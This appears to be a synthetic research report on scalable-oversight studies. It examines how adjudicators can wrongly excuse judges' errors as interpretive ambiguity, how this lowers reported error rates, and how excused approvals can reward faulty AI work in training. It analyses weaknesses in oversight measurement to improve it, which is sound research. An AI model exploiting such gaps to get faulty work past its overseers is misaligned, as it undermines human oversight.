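# Mistaking judging errors for legitimate interpretive disagreement in oversight studies

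## What oversight studies measure and where ambiguity enters

An oversight study tests how well a judge, who may be a person or another AI system, can assess work that is hard for the judge to check. The judge decides whether an AI's output is acceptable without seeing the reference answer, a second verdict on the same output that usually comes from experts, automatic tests or the task's author. Researchers count how often the two verdicts agree over many outputs and report the result as the judge's accuracy or error rate.

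Developers train AI systems partly on the approval of judges, and rely on approval again when deciding whether to use the results. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) use "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills that matter. In real use, nobody may be able to notice that a judge has approved something faulty. Oversight studies address this worry by recreating the situation with someone present who knows the answer.

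The comparison assumes that the judge and the reference answer address the same question. If careful people can read the task in two ways, a mismatch may mean that the judge was wrong, or only that the judge and the expert answered different questions.

### The sandwiching design

Many oversight studies use a design called sandwiching, in which an AI model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts understand the task and want to do it well but lack some skill or knowledge it requires. The model has most of the relevant knowledge but does not reliably use it. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model without any help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. The experts, who can evaluate the result reliably, take part only at the end, when they assess how well the non-experts did.

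Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version of a proposal that had not been tested before. Five people answered difficult exam questions, and five others answered questions about a story of some 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was not enough time to read it. Alone, they got 57% of the exam questions and 49% of the story questions right. When they could chat with an AI assistant, the figures rose to 75% and 77%, about ten points above the assistant's best scores alone. The averages leave out one person per task who did too well unaided to serve as the non-expert the design requires. The scores come from a 2022 model and are weak evidence about current systems. The more durable finding is that confidence was a poor guard against mistakes. When the group's combined vote reached the highest confidence on the scale, it was still wrong on 19% of the exam questions and 12%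 of the story questions.

Later studies keep the gap in knowledge but change other parts of the design. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) had online workers rate the factual accuracy of statements with various kinds of AI assistance. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used judges who had not read the story under debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats the outcome of a debate as a reward signal for training.

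The 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues largely avoids ambiguity by design. They used the existing answer keys of two test sets in place of experts, and they list the restriction to "unambiguous multiple-choice questions" as a limitation. Much of the work people want to give AI systems is less clear-cut. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) separate crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which reasonable experts may disagree. They are mainly concerned with fuzzy tasks where human judgement is also systematically flawed. They note that current oversight protocols assume a single human who can judge each part of a problem clearly and correctly. On fuzzy tasks, a mismatch between the judge and the experts is hard to interpret, because the experts may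 differ for good reasons and the judge may also be wrong on the same item.

One way to avoid this difficulty is to fix the meaning of the task in advance. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) ran a sandwich experiment on software planning, in which a user starts with a loose request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform" and the AI must write a full requirements document. For each of 37 test cases, they wrote a detailed requirements document based on a real website, stipulated that this was what the user wanted, and scored the AI's document by the fraction of those requirements it satisfied. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the writer, asking a simulated user a structured series of questions gave a score of 0.554, compared with 0.359 for ordinary chat. The score has a definite meaning only because the researchers had already decided what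 the request meant, since a judge who saw only the one-line request could accept many different plans.

Zhou and colleagues also name two separate problems users have. Users give incomplete instructions, which is the specification gap, and they cannot properly check the output, which is the verification gap. Ambiguity comes from the specification gap, and most judging errors come from the verification gap. An oversight study of an open-ended task usually has both gaps.

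### One request, three summaries

Suppose a company is about to sign a supply contract, and a manager asks an AI system to "summarise the main risks in this contract on one page". By far the largest financial risk is an indemnity that requires the company to cover certain of the supplier's losses, with no upper limit. One bad claim could bankrupt the company. The contract also includes penalties for late payment, a duty to pass on customers' personal details, and a clause that lets the supplier use the company's name in its advertising.

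The AI produces three summaries on different occasions. The finance-only summary describes the indemnity and the penalties. The all-risks summary describes both of those and the privacy and reputation problems. The third is well written and covers penalties, privacy and reputation, but leaves out the indemnity.

The wording supports two readings of "risks." A careful reader might take it to mean ways of losing money, which is what many managers want to know about a supply contract. Another might take it to mean any way the contract could hurt the company.

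| Summary | If "risks" means financial risks | If "risks" means risks of every kind |
|---|---|---|
| Finance-only | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
| All-risks | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Indemnity left out | Not acceptable | Not acceptable |

A non-expert now judges the summaries, and a contract lawyer's verdicts serve as the reference answer. The lawyer reads the request broadly and rejects the finance-only summary, while the judge takes the request to be about money and approves the summary. This disagreement is interpretive because the verdicts differ through two readings that the request supports. Counting it against the judge would be unfair.

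If the judge also approves the summary without the indemnity, the two readings no longer matter. The clause belongs on the page whether the manager wanted financial risks or all risks. This is a judge error, meaning a verdict that is wrong under every reading the task supports, or wrong under the reading the judge was using. Since the judge let a faulty output through, it is also a false pass. (The example depends on the indemnity being ruinous. If the largest financial risk in the contract were a small late fee, a broad reader could reasonably leave it out.)

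Oversight studies should count false passes separately, because a high overall agreement rate can hide them. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on everyday tasks, had human annotators re-grade a sample of an AI judge's decisions without seeing its verdicts. Where the annotators reached a consensus, the judge agreed with it 89.9% of the time. But the judge passed 12 of the 76 criteria that the annotators failed (about 16%), and failed 16 of the 202 that they passed (8%). The sample was stratified by verdict, so these are not rates for the benchmark as a whole. Each criterion was one short true-or-false statement, which leaves less room for rival readings than a request like the manager's, but may still leave some.

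### Ambiguity and vagueness

The manager's request may not be ambiguous in the sense used in philosophy of language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) reserves the word for expressions with several meanings, such as "bat", and distinguishes them from expressions that merely leave a detail open. For example, "I'm visiting one of my sisters" has one clear meaning but doesn't specify which sister. "Risks" in the manager's request is probably of this second type. The distinction matters little for oversight studies because judges can diverge in either case, so from here on this report calls a task ambiguous if competent readers can support more than one reading of what is asked.

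Ambiguity depends on the whole task, including the instructions, and not only on the material. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement among annotators, points out that the same text can be unambiguous under one formulation of a task and ambiguous under another. If the manager had written "financial, legal and reputational risks", the finance-only summary would have been clearly inadequate, even though the contract was the same.

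*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes vagueness, by contrast, as a single meaning with fuzzy boundaries, so the difficulty is in applying the term rather than choosing among its meanings. A term can be both ambiguous and vague. "Harmful" may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and even after a reader has settled on emotional harm, it is often unclear whether a given case qualifies. The manager's word "main" is vague. Two judges may agree that the request concerns financial risks and still differ over whether a modest late-payment penalty is a main one. Further study of the contract might not help them, since borderline cases are "inquiry resistant", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it in its discussion of vagueness.

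This kind of split doesn't fit the other definitions well, because the two judges read the task the same way and neither is obviously wrong. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) allows an item to have more than one correct response because of either ambiguity or vagueness, which seems right for true borderline cases. But a vague term still has clear cases, and any sensible reading of "main" includes a potentially bankrupting clause.

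### When a reading is defensible

It is not enough, then, for a task to be ambiguous. The manager's request is ambiguous, and approving the summary without the indemnity is an error all the same. To decide whether ambiguity accounts for a particular verdict, one has to look at the reading behind that verdict. A reading is defensible if it meets three conditions:

1. The task supports the reading.
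2. The judge used the reading when judging.
3. The verdict follows from the reading.

The first condition excludes readings that the words allow in isolation but the situation rules out. The encyclopedia entry on ambiguity gives the example of an order for filet mignon, which does not specify cooked or raw. A restaurant customer who gets it raw will say that this was not what they meant, while a customer at the butcher's expects it raw. Similarly, a judge could defend approving the summary that omitted the indemnity by saying that "main risks" meant the risks easiest to explain on one page. But a manager deciding whether to sign a contract has no use for such a summary, and nothing in the request supports that reading.

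The second condition is that the judge actually used the reading that would justify the verdict. A judge might take the request to cover risks of every kind, skim the finance-only summary, and approve it without noticing that privacy was missing. Reading the request as covering only financial risks would have justified the approval, but this judge did not read it that way. The verdict was wrong by the judge's own standard, and it is evidence of careless checking that may well recur on outputs that no second reading would justify.

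Judges fail the third condition when they have a sound reading but misapply it. Someone who was looking only for financial risks but approved the summary that omitted the indemnity met the first two conditions and still made an error. Judges also fail the third condition when the stated standard does not determine a verdict. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examined grading rubrics that list several criteria without specifying which takes priority when they conflict. On 1,345 such conflicts, six AI judges in their non-reasoning configurations picked winners that the rubric did not support in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the judge. Such a verdict can match a human evaluator's without following from the rubric, so agreement with the reference answer does not establish that the judging was sound.

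An after-the-fact excuse is a reading that someone offers to justify a verdict but that fails at least one of the three conditions. The term does not imply dishonesty, because a judge who looks back and finds a reading that fits the verdict may sincerely believe that it was the reason for the verdict.

The three conditions are this report's working definition, which combines distinctions that various researchers draw separately. The field has no agreed standard of this form. The closest existing distinction is probably the one Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) draw in *VariErr NLI* between label variation, where annotators assign different labels for valid reasons, and annotation error, where the reasons are invalid. They had four people label 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed and explain each label, then asked the same people at least a month later whether each explanation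 made sense. On 188 of the items, at least one label lost the support of everyone who had given it. Disagreement that looks legitimate can therefore contain a good deal of error, even by the annotators' own account.

The adjudicator decides whether a disagreement was the judge's error or a matter of interpretation, and studies fill this role in very different ways. In *EduPanel* (2026), which tested an AI judge of teaching videos, a researcher set the correct scores after reviewing twelve experts' blind ratings, their discussion and the AI's own commentary. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) first checks that experts can apply the standards consistently, and only then compares the AI judge with adjudicated expert labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) decides by rule, counting a text as ambiguous if two human coders disagree about it. *GAIN* (2026),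 a benchmark of decisions about whether to comply with a norm, deviate from it or escalate, found agreement among its annotators barely above chance (0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect). It interprets this result "not as a shortcoming" of the benchmark but as confirmation that the scenarios are genuine dilemmas, as designed.

In the case of the judge who skimmed the finance-only summary, a rule based on disagreement between coders would probably classify the item as ambiguous without further investigation, whereas a researcher who asked what the judge had been looking for might record an error. Who should decide whether a disagreement meets the three conditions, and what do they need to know about the judge?

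## How a disagreement comes to be recorded as ambiguity

An adjudicator often has little evidence. In the contract example, the file might contain only the manager's request, the finance-only summary, the judge's approval and the lawyer's rejection. The adjudicator can use these to check two of the three conditions for a defensible reading, but not whether the judge used that reading. The file would look the same whether the judge was considering only the finances or had skimmed the page. If the adjudicator records "unclear task" in both cases, the count of judge errors will omit a careless approval.

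How often adjudicators record a disagreement as ambiguity depends on who they are, what they can see, which categories they may use, and what they do with cases they cannot settle.

The adjudicator is often someone who built the judge or designed the study, since those people know the task best. They also have a stake in the result, because each disagreement they attribute to an ambiguous task rather than to judge error makes the judge look more reliable. Someone who has spent months writing a judge's instructions knows what the judge was supposed to do, and can easily think of a reason for its verdict.

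Knowing the judge's verdict makes it even easier to mistake an error for ambiguity. An adjudicator who knows that the judge approved a summary will tend to look for a reading of the request that makes approval correct, and a loosely worded request usually has one. It would be safer to write down the readings the request supports, and the verdict each one requires, before looking at the judge's verdict.

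Suppose the adjudicator must choose between "judge error" and "unclear task" but cannot tell which applies. If "judge error" requires positive proof, every doubtful case goes to "unclear task" by default. The opposite default would blame judges for real ambiguity. A separate category for unresolved cases avoids both problems but makes the result less tidy. None of the studies below measured how strongly these pressures affect the outcome, but some of them are visible in the published procedures.

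### Two estimates from the same debates

In a study by Michael and colleagues, judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they had not read, after debaters who had read it argued for each answer. In 154 debates between humans, the judges picked the answer marked correct 84% of the time. Michael and colleagues published enough detail to compare two ways of estimating how much of the 16-point shortfall was due to the questions.

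One estimate comes from the debaters, who saw the marked answer after each debate and rated from 1 to 5 whether it was correct. A 3 meant that the point was disputable and favoured each answer equally. Debaters gave a 3 in 10% of cases, a 2 in 1% and a 1 in 2%. The researchers counted each 3 as a coin flip, so even an ideal judge would lose 5 points. If the cases rated 1 or 2 also count as lost, the judge loses another 3. The rounded figures give a ceiling of 92%, and the paper puts it at about 92.5%. On this estimate, the questions account for 7.5 of the 16 missing points, or nearly half.

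The researchers also tagged each debate that judges got wrong with one or more causes. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 24 such debates. In 13% of them (three debates), the researchers found a bad question, meaning one with a false presupposition or a plainly wrong answer marked as correct. In 8% (two debates), the question depended on slight differences in meaning, and in 4% (one debate), the story only implied the correct answer. Because a debate could have several tags, these three causes cover at most six of the 24 debates, or a quarter of the shortfall (4 points).

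Most of the gap between 7.5 points and 4 probably comes from the coin-flip assumption. The researchers had told the judges to pick the answer that the question writer had marked as correct, and a judge can often guess what a writer had in mind even when the question is poor. One debate was about the specialties of two doctors in a science fiction story. The story gives them as medicine and surgery, but the options were "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown", so both were wrong. One debater admitted this at once, then argued about what the question writer must have been thinking. The judge, who said they were "deeply confused", put 60% on "Unknown", and the verdict counted as correct.

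Michael and colleagues caution that the true ceiling may be higher than their figure of 92.5%, because debaters may have been able to guess the intended answer while believing it wrong. The effect could be large. If judges could identify the marked answer on disputable questions four times in five, those questions would lower the ceiling by 2 points instead of 5.

The two estimates also differ in what they attribute to the question. A debater could give a 3 to any question with something to be said on both sides, whereas the bad-question tag required a definite defect. Subtracting from a ceiling attributes every expected loss on a disputable item to the question, including losses where the judge ignored a clear argument, which are still judging errors. The tags are the better guide to why judges went wrong because they concern particular verdicts, but 24 debates is a small sample, and reclassifying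 one or two would change the percentages noticeably.

Both estimates came from people with a stake in the debates. One of the two debaters in each debate had just argued that the marked answer was wrong, and the feedback form began with a question about why they had won or lost. All four authors who worked on the error analysis had also been debaters and judges in the project, so they may have tagged some debates in which they had taken part. The results show little sign that this made them generous to judges. They attributed 38% of the wrong verdicts at least partly to a judge who failed to notice a clear argument, and 25% to a judge who stopped after a single round.

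In 17% of the wrong debates (four of the 24), the judge "misread or misinterpreted the question", which the researchers listed as a judge error. This label covers both a judge who overlooks the word "not" and one who takes "risks" to mean financial risks, though the second has misinterpreted the request only from the lawyer's point of view. If an adjudicator attributed all four debates to the questions instead, the questions would account for up to ten of the 24, or 42%, which is close to the estimate from the ceiling.

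The researchers' choice was reasonable in this experiment because the judges' job was to find the marked answer, and reading a question in a way its writer did not intend was a failure at that job. The same choice would be harder to defend in a study of open-ended requests. Michael and colleagues point out that when real users ask the questions, someone has to resolve the ambiguity from the user's situation and purposes, without an answer key.

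### What a missing category does

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same collection of stories but had AI systems debate. Human judges gave 953 verdicts, some on debates and some on sessions with a single AI adviser, and 161 were wrong. For each wrong verdict, the researchers read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story. The table compares the main causes that each study recorded for wrong verdicts in debates. A wrong verdict could have several causes, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

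| Cause | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question flawed or marked answer plainly wrong | 13% | No category |
| Question hinges on slight differences in meaning | 8% | No category |
| Correct answer only implicit in the story | 4% | 14% |
| Judge misread or misinterpreted the question | 17% | No category |
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
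| Debater for the correct answer used evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |

Khan and colleagues had good reason to expect few bad questions, because they kept only those that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous. But such filtering doesn't guarantee good questions. Michael and colleagues also required all such annotators to answer correctly, and their debaters still rated 13% of the marked answers 3 or lower.

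The second study had no category for defective questions that survived the filter. The researchers would have had to record any such question as something else, perhaps as an implicit answer or as a failure by the judge or a debater. So the 14% for implicit answers may include some questions that Michael and colleagues would have called bad, but we can't tell from the published percentages. A study without a category for task defects will make its judges look somewhat worse than they are, while a broad "unclear task" category will make them look better.

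Khan and colleagues had good evidence of what individual judges were thinking. In 4% of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge's explanation supported one answer but the judge had accidentally selected the other. An adjudicator who saw only the verdict could not have distinguished this slip from a considered mistake. The judges received no feedback after their initial training, so they could not have shaped their explanations to fit an answer they learned later. Michael and colleagues revealed the answer before collecting their judges' accounts of what went wrong, although their transcripts preserve the comments and probabilities that judges entered during the debate.

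### Blaming the task in general

In both debate studies, researchers looked at the wrong verdicts one by one. Many recent evaluations of AI judges instead compare how much the judge and people disagree overall to how much people disagree with each other. If the two are similar, the evaluations attribute much of the disagreement to the task.

*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) presents STEVO-Bench, which tests whether AI video generators keep a process going while it is out of view. For example, a lit match should have burned further down by the time the camera turns back to it. AI judges, called verifiers, answer yes or no on five criteria for each video. To check the verifiers, the researchers had three crowdworkers answer the same questions about 180 videos.

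Ma and colleagues write that most of the videos on which verifiers and people disagreed "exhibit some inherent ambiguity". Some of it concerns thresholds, such as how dark a room must be before the lights count as off, and some concerns which small glitches are serious enough to fail a video. They conclude that where such ambiguity is present, the disagreement comes from the task, and neither the verifiers nor the people are at fault. They acknowledge that the verifiers also make occasional mistakes.

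The thresholds are a real problem and are clearly vague. But to show that ambiguity explains *most* of the disagreements, Ma and colleagues would need a count, and they offer only examples and a correlation.

The paper shows six examples of disagreement, and the captions of at least two describe clear verifier mistakes. In one, the verifier judged that a fast-moving stick had teleported. In the other, it failed a video for physical implausibility because nothing had changed, a verdict that no reading of the task supports, since the instructions explicitly said that a lack of change was a separate matter and should not be flagged. Six selected examples cannot show whether such mistakes are common or rare.

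The verifier agreed less with the three annotators on videos where they agreed less with each other, and this correlation was statistically very strong for every criterion. Ma and colleagues take this to mean that a video on which the verifier disagrees with people is probably hard for people too. But part of the correlation follows from arithmetic. The verifier can match all three annotators when they agree, but when they split two to one on a yes-or-no question, any answer it gives must contradict at least one of them.

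A verifier could be right on 80% of the videos where the annotators agree and guess at random on the others. Its average agreement with the annotators would then be 80% on the unanimous videos and 50% on the split ones. The expected correlation would still appear, even though the verifier got a fifth of the clear cases wrong.

Ma and colleagues also argue that a verifier has reached the practical ceiling when it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. Theirs did so on most criteria. They name physical plausibility as the only criterion on which it lagged, but by their own figures it also lagged on coherence (whether the video looks like one continuous recording). The annotators agreed with each other on coherence 91% of the time, and the verifier agreed with them 86% of the time. On another measure, which allows for uneven numbers of passes and failures, the verifier did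 better than the annotators. Even similar rates of disagreement can have different causes. The annotators might split over borderline videos while the verifier makes mistakes on clear ones.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined how AI models respond when a user disputes their claims. An AI judge classified each response by whether the model had maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judge scored 0.52 against a human coder, and two human coders scored 0.54 against each other. The paper interprets this as a sign that much of the difficulty comes from the fine distinctions between the categories and is not specific to the AI judge. But even with similar scores, the judge could be making many errors that the human coders do not.

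The researchers also checked the items on which both human coders had independently agreed, and the judge gave the same label only 44.9% of the time. When they reduced the four categories to a choice between keeping the claim and dropping it, the figure rose to 85.2%. The judge therefore had trouble mostly with the fine distinctions, but this doesn't show that those distinctions were unclear. Some of the coders' agreement will have been chance, but probably not enough to explain why the judge departed from it so often.

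*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* avoids the arithmetical problem in the STEVO-Bench correlation. Its researchers excluded one human coder at a time, used the remaining coders to identify the texts that divide people, and then compared the AI model with the excluded coder. In the studies where human coders were less reliable, the model's agreement fell from about 0.81 to 0.65 on the divisive texts. This is better evidence that people and models have trouble with the same material. The paper goes further and concludes that much of the disagreement reflects ambiguity in the text or the coding instructions rather than error specific to the models.

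That conclusion confuses hard items with ambiguous ones. Suppose three non-experts judge the contract summary that leaves out the ruinous indemnity. The clause is on page 40 of the contract, and only one of them finds it. The panel splits two to one, and an adjudicator who equates splits with ambiguity would record the task as unclear. But approving that summary is wrong on either reading of "risks", and the two people who approved it both made a false pass because they missed the clause. If an AI judge missed it too, that would still be an error, though not one specific to AI.

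AI judges can also have their own bias when they and humans find the same cases hard. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, found that its AI judges agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, and that people disagreed more often on answers that divided the judges. Both findings are consistent with some cases being hard for everyone, but the two judges were also lenient towards the strongest models. They agreed in accepting 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that humans had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. Looking for disagreement between the judges would not reveal these cases, because the judges agreed on all of them.

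Counting disagreements by cause is laborious but feasible. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) compared an AI judge with a human annotator on 521 fields from AI-written bibliography entries. They disagreed on 102, and two patterns accounted for 66 of those. The first involved the type of publication. The human followed a guideline that counted related types as partial matches, while the judge labelled all mismatches alike. Because a written rule covered these cases, an adjudicator need not call them ambiguous. In the second pattern, one entry had the identifier of a preprint and the other had that of the published version. It is easier to imagine a case for two readings here. The remaining 36 disagreements fit neither pattern, and a careful adjudicator would leave them unexplained rather than attribute them to ambiguity in the task.

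### Sorting disagreements before assigning blame

Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, proposes a procedure that makes the adjudicator identify the source of a disagreement before anyone releases a label. The protocol is for evaluations that turn on how an AI model interprets language, such as whether it obeys a command that merely appears in a web page it was asked to summarise. Evaluators first record their verdicts separately, with no pressure to reach a consensus. An adjudicator then assigns each disagreement to one of four sources:

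- **Coding or protocol error**, such as an evaluator's slip or confusion about the codebook.
- **Information or context effects**, where evaluators had different information or the context changed their answers.
- **Defects in the item**, including ambiguous wording and internal contradictions.
- **Conflict or instability in what the evaluation measures**, where criteria pull in different directions or a policy has no clear boundary.

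The contract example could produce any of these. The judge who skimmed the summary made a coding error. If the lawyer had seen an email in which the manager mentioned reputational worries, and the judge had not, they would have disagreed because they had different information. If both had only the bare request and read "risks" differently, the wording caused the disagreement. If one evaluator was grading completeness and the other usefulness to a busy manager, their criteria conflicted. A form that offers only "judge error" and "unclear task" would probably group the last three together, although each needs a different remedy.

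Reynolds's protocol also lets the adjudicator keep cases they cannot settle in the dataset as "diagnostic ambiguity", instead of forcing a verdict or discarding them. In the next planned study, evaluators may write down their reasons, but adjudicators may read these only after naming the particular label or rubric question in dispute. This should make it harder to look through the explanations for an excuse.

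A small pilot with three AI models tested the protocol on an item that gave two conflicting instructions about which colour to output, then told the model to follow "the previous instruction". The reference answer, which Reynolds had fixed in advance, was to ask for clarification or point out the ambiguity. All three models instead named a colour, two choosing blue and one green. Reynolds had labelled these responses as capability failures but came to doubt the label, since choosing one available reading is not an inability. The split also suggested that the reference answer might not be the only defensible one.

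Reynolds declined to rewrite the reference answer to excuse the models, because the protocol forbids revising it after seeing their responses. The item will go to adjudicators who have not seen those responses. In the meantime, Reynolds reports that the models handled both halves of a test pair correctly in 12 of 24 cases, or in 12 of 21 with the disputed cases excluded. The pilot tested models rather than judges, but the same rule would keep an adjudicator from revising a reference answer to excuse a judge.

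Most of the procedure has not yet been carried out. In the pilot, a single adjudicator, Reynolds, labelled responses to items that Reynolds had also written. The independent adjudication has not yet taken place, so nobody knows how often two adjudicators would assign the same disagreement to the same source. The category of coding or protocol error also combines evaluators' own mistakes with faults in the codebook, so even a complete set of classifications would not directly show how many errors judges made. An adjudicator would still have to decide, for each case in that category, whether the judge had failed to follow clear instructions or had never received any.

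## What misclassification does to reported error rates

Adjudicators can excuse a real judge error as a matter of interpretation, or blame the judge for a verdict that follows from a defensible reading. A study's reported error rate depends on how often each happens, as well as on how good the judge is.

Let *e* be the share of all verdicts that are judge errors, and *d* the share that differ from the reference answer only because the judge read the task in another defensible way. Adjudicators record some share *s* of the errors as interpretive disagreement. This share is the excusal rate. They also correctly excuse a share *t* of the legitimate disagreements. The errors on record are the judge errors they did not excuse plus the legitimate disagreements they failed to excuse:

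reported error rate = e(1 − s) + d(1 − t)

Suppose a study collects 1,000 verdicts, of which 120 are judge errors and 80 are legitimate disagreements. The adjudicators excuse half of the errors (s = 0.5) and 90% of the legitimate disagreements (t = 0.9).

| | Recorded as judge error | Recorded as interpretive disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge errors | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Legitimate disagreements | 8 | 72 | 80 |
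| All disagreements | 68 | 132 | 200 |

If the researchers count the excused cases as correct, they report 68 errors in 1,000 verdicts, or 6.8%. If they drop the excused cases instead, the denominator shrinks to 868 and the rate rises to 7.8%. The true rate is 12%. (Dropping only the 80 legitimate disagreements would give 120 errors in 920 verdicts, or 13%, which is the fairer comparison for the 7.8%.)

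The two kinds of misclassification cancel out only when the number of errors excused as disagreements equals the number of legitimate disagreements counted as errors. Here the adjudicators counted eight legitimate disagreements as errors, so excusing more than eight of the 120 real errors (about 7%) would make the reported error rate lower than the true rate.

### What a reader can infer without the excusal rate

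Researchers can publish only the bottom row of the table, because filling in the other two rows would require knowing which classifications were wrong. A judge with 68 errors and 132 legitimate disagreements, all classified correctly, would produce the same bottom row, as would many combinations in between.

A reader can still put limits on the error rate, which is 6.8% if every excused case was a legitimate disagreement and 20% if every one was an error. This range is wide, but it contains the true rate, whereas a reader who took 6.8% or 7.8% at face value would be off by more than four points. Readers can't calculate the range if a study publishes its error rate without the number of excused cases.

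Each end of the range rests on an assumption. The lower end, 6.8%, is a strict minimum only if every recorded error is real. In the example eight are not, so a reader who suspects that the adjudicators were sometimes too harsh shouldn't treat it as one.

The upper end and the formula are valid only if every verdict that matches the reference answer is right, but reference answers can be wrong. In the debates that Michael and colleagues studied, debaters judged about 3% of the reference answers more likely wrong than right. If judges had matched a wrong reference answer in 3% of the 800 apparent agreements, there would be 24 more errors and the upper end would rise to 22.4%.

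A verdict can also match a sound reference answer by luck. If the contract lawyer had also approved the finance-only summary, the judge who only skimmed it would have agreed with the reference answer. Nobody adjudicates agreements, so nobody would have classified this error.

### Comparing two methods

Researchers often care less about the exact error rate than about which of two oversight methods works better. If adjudicators excuse errors at the same rate for both methods, and legitimate disagreements are equally common and treated alike, the ranking stays the same. For example, if one method has 12% errors and another has 9%, with *s* at 0.5 for both and *d* and *t* as before, the reported rates are 6.8% and 5.3%. The gap is half as large, but the second method still has the lower rate.

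Now suppose that the adjudicators excuse 70% of the errors made with the worse method and 30% of those made with the better one. The reported rates become:

- 0.12 × 0.3 + 0.08 × 0.1 = 4.4% for the method with 12% errors
- 0.09 × 0.7 + 0.08 × 0.1 = 7.1% for the method with 9% errors

The method that makes a third more errors now appears much safer than the other. A smaller gap between the excusal rates can also reverse the ranking. For example, it reverses if adjudicators excuse 30% of the better method's errors and more than 47.5% of the other's.

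Adjudicators could easily excuse errors at different rates for two methods even if nobody favours either one. One method might leave a long transcript in which the judge and an AI assistant discuss what the task means, while the other leaves only a verdict. An adjudicator looking for a reading that justifies the verdict will find more material in the transcript. Different teams might also adjudicate the two methods, with different instructions about doubtful cases.

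The ranges give some protection here because they overlap. They run from 4.4% to 20% for the worse method and from 7.1% to 17% for the better one, so a careful reader would not rank the two. Ranking by total disagreement, 20% against 17%, gives the right order in this example, but only because legitimate disagreement is equally common under both methods. A method that encouraged judges to think harder about what the user wanted might produce more legitimate disagreement.

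### Why more data does not help

A larger sample reduces the error due to chance. With 1,000 independent verdicts, a reported rate of 6.8% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5.2% to 8.4%. With 100,000 verdicts, the interval narrows to about 6.6% to 7.0%. The true rate of 12% lies outside both intervals. If the adjudicators keep excusing half of the errors, the extra data only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity and may well make readers more confident in it.

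Hiring more adjudicators has the same limitation if they all follow the same instructions and see the same files with little evidence. Reducing the bias requires better evidence about individual cases or a separate estimate of the excusal rate, for example from re-examining a sample of excused verdicts.

### Excused verdicts as training rewards

Misclassification has different consequences if a developer also uses the verdicts to train an AI model. Suppose that in all 200 disagreements in the example, the judge approved an output that fails under the reference answer, so all 120 judge errors are false passes. The developer rewards the model for each output the judge approved, but reverses the reward where the adjudicators recorded a judge error.

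This leaves 132 excused approvals in the training data as rewards, and 60 of them (45%) reward the model for faulty work. The evaluation has understated the error rate by about five points, but a developer who saw only the 6.8% figure would have no reason to suspect that the excused approvals are wrong so often.

The 60 faulty outputs are also a biased sample of the model's faults, because the adjudicators corrected the faults they could not explain away and left those they could excuse with some interpretation. If they accepted that "main risks" might mean the risks easiest to explain on one page, the model would be rewarded for leaving out the ruinous indemnity, but not for putting the wrong company's name on a summary. These mistakes in the rewards consistently favour one type of fault, whereas random mistakes would mostly slow learning.

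Dropping the excused cases from training removes the 60 bad rewards, but also 72 good ones. It doesn't teach the model to avoid excusable faults, because the model is still penalized only for faults that adjudicators don't excuse. Whether or not the excused cases are dropped, training can raise the excusal rate, because adjudicators excuse a growing share of the faults that remain. An excusal rate measured before training may therefore be too low for the trained model.

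### The same dispute in firearms examination

Forensic scientists have argued for years over a very similar problem. Firearms examiners compare microscopic marks on two bullets or cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun fired both. They can answer "identification" (the same gun), "elimination" (different guns) or "inconclusive". In a validation study, researchers know which gun fired each item, so they can mark identifications and eliminations as right or wrong. But two items either came from the same gun or did not, and neither fact makes "inconclusive" the right answer.

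An inconclusive answer may mean that the marks were too poor for anyone to judge, or that the examiner missed something a better examiner would have seen. Researchers have counted these answers as correct, counted them as errors, or dropped them.

Much of the argument concerns a 2014 study by Baldwin and colleagues, in which 218 examiners compared cartridge cases from Ruger pistols. Epstein and Epstein (2020), in a newsletter, give the counts for the 2,178 comparisons of cases from different guns. Examiners correctly eliminated 1,421 pairs, wrongly identified 22 as coming from the same gun, and called 735 inconclusive. The study counted the inconclusive answers as correct and reported a false-positive rate of 1.0%. A panel of scientific advisers to the US president excluded them and got 1.5%. Scurich and Dror (2020) point out in *Continued confusion about inconclusives and error rates* that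 counting them as errors gives 35%.

Other studies show the same pattern. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) recalculated the results of a fingerprint study and of the bullet comparisons in an FBI study. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) had estimated a false-positive rate of 0.656% for those bullet comparisons. The handwriting figures come from *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (Kukucka, 2022), except the last, which follows from Kukucka's counts.

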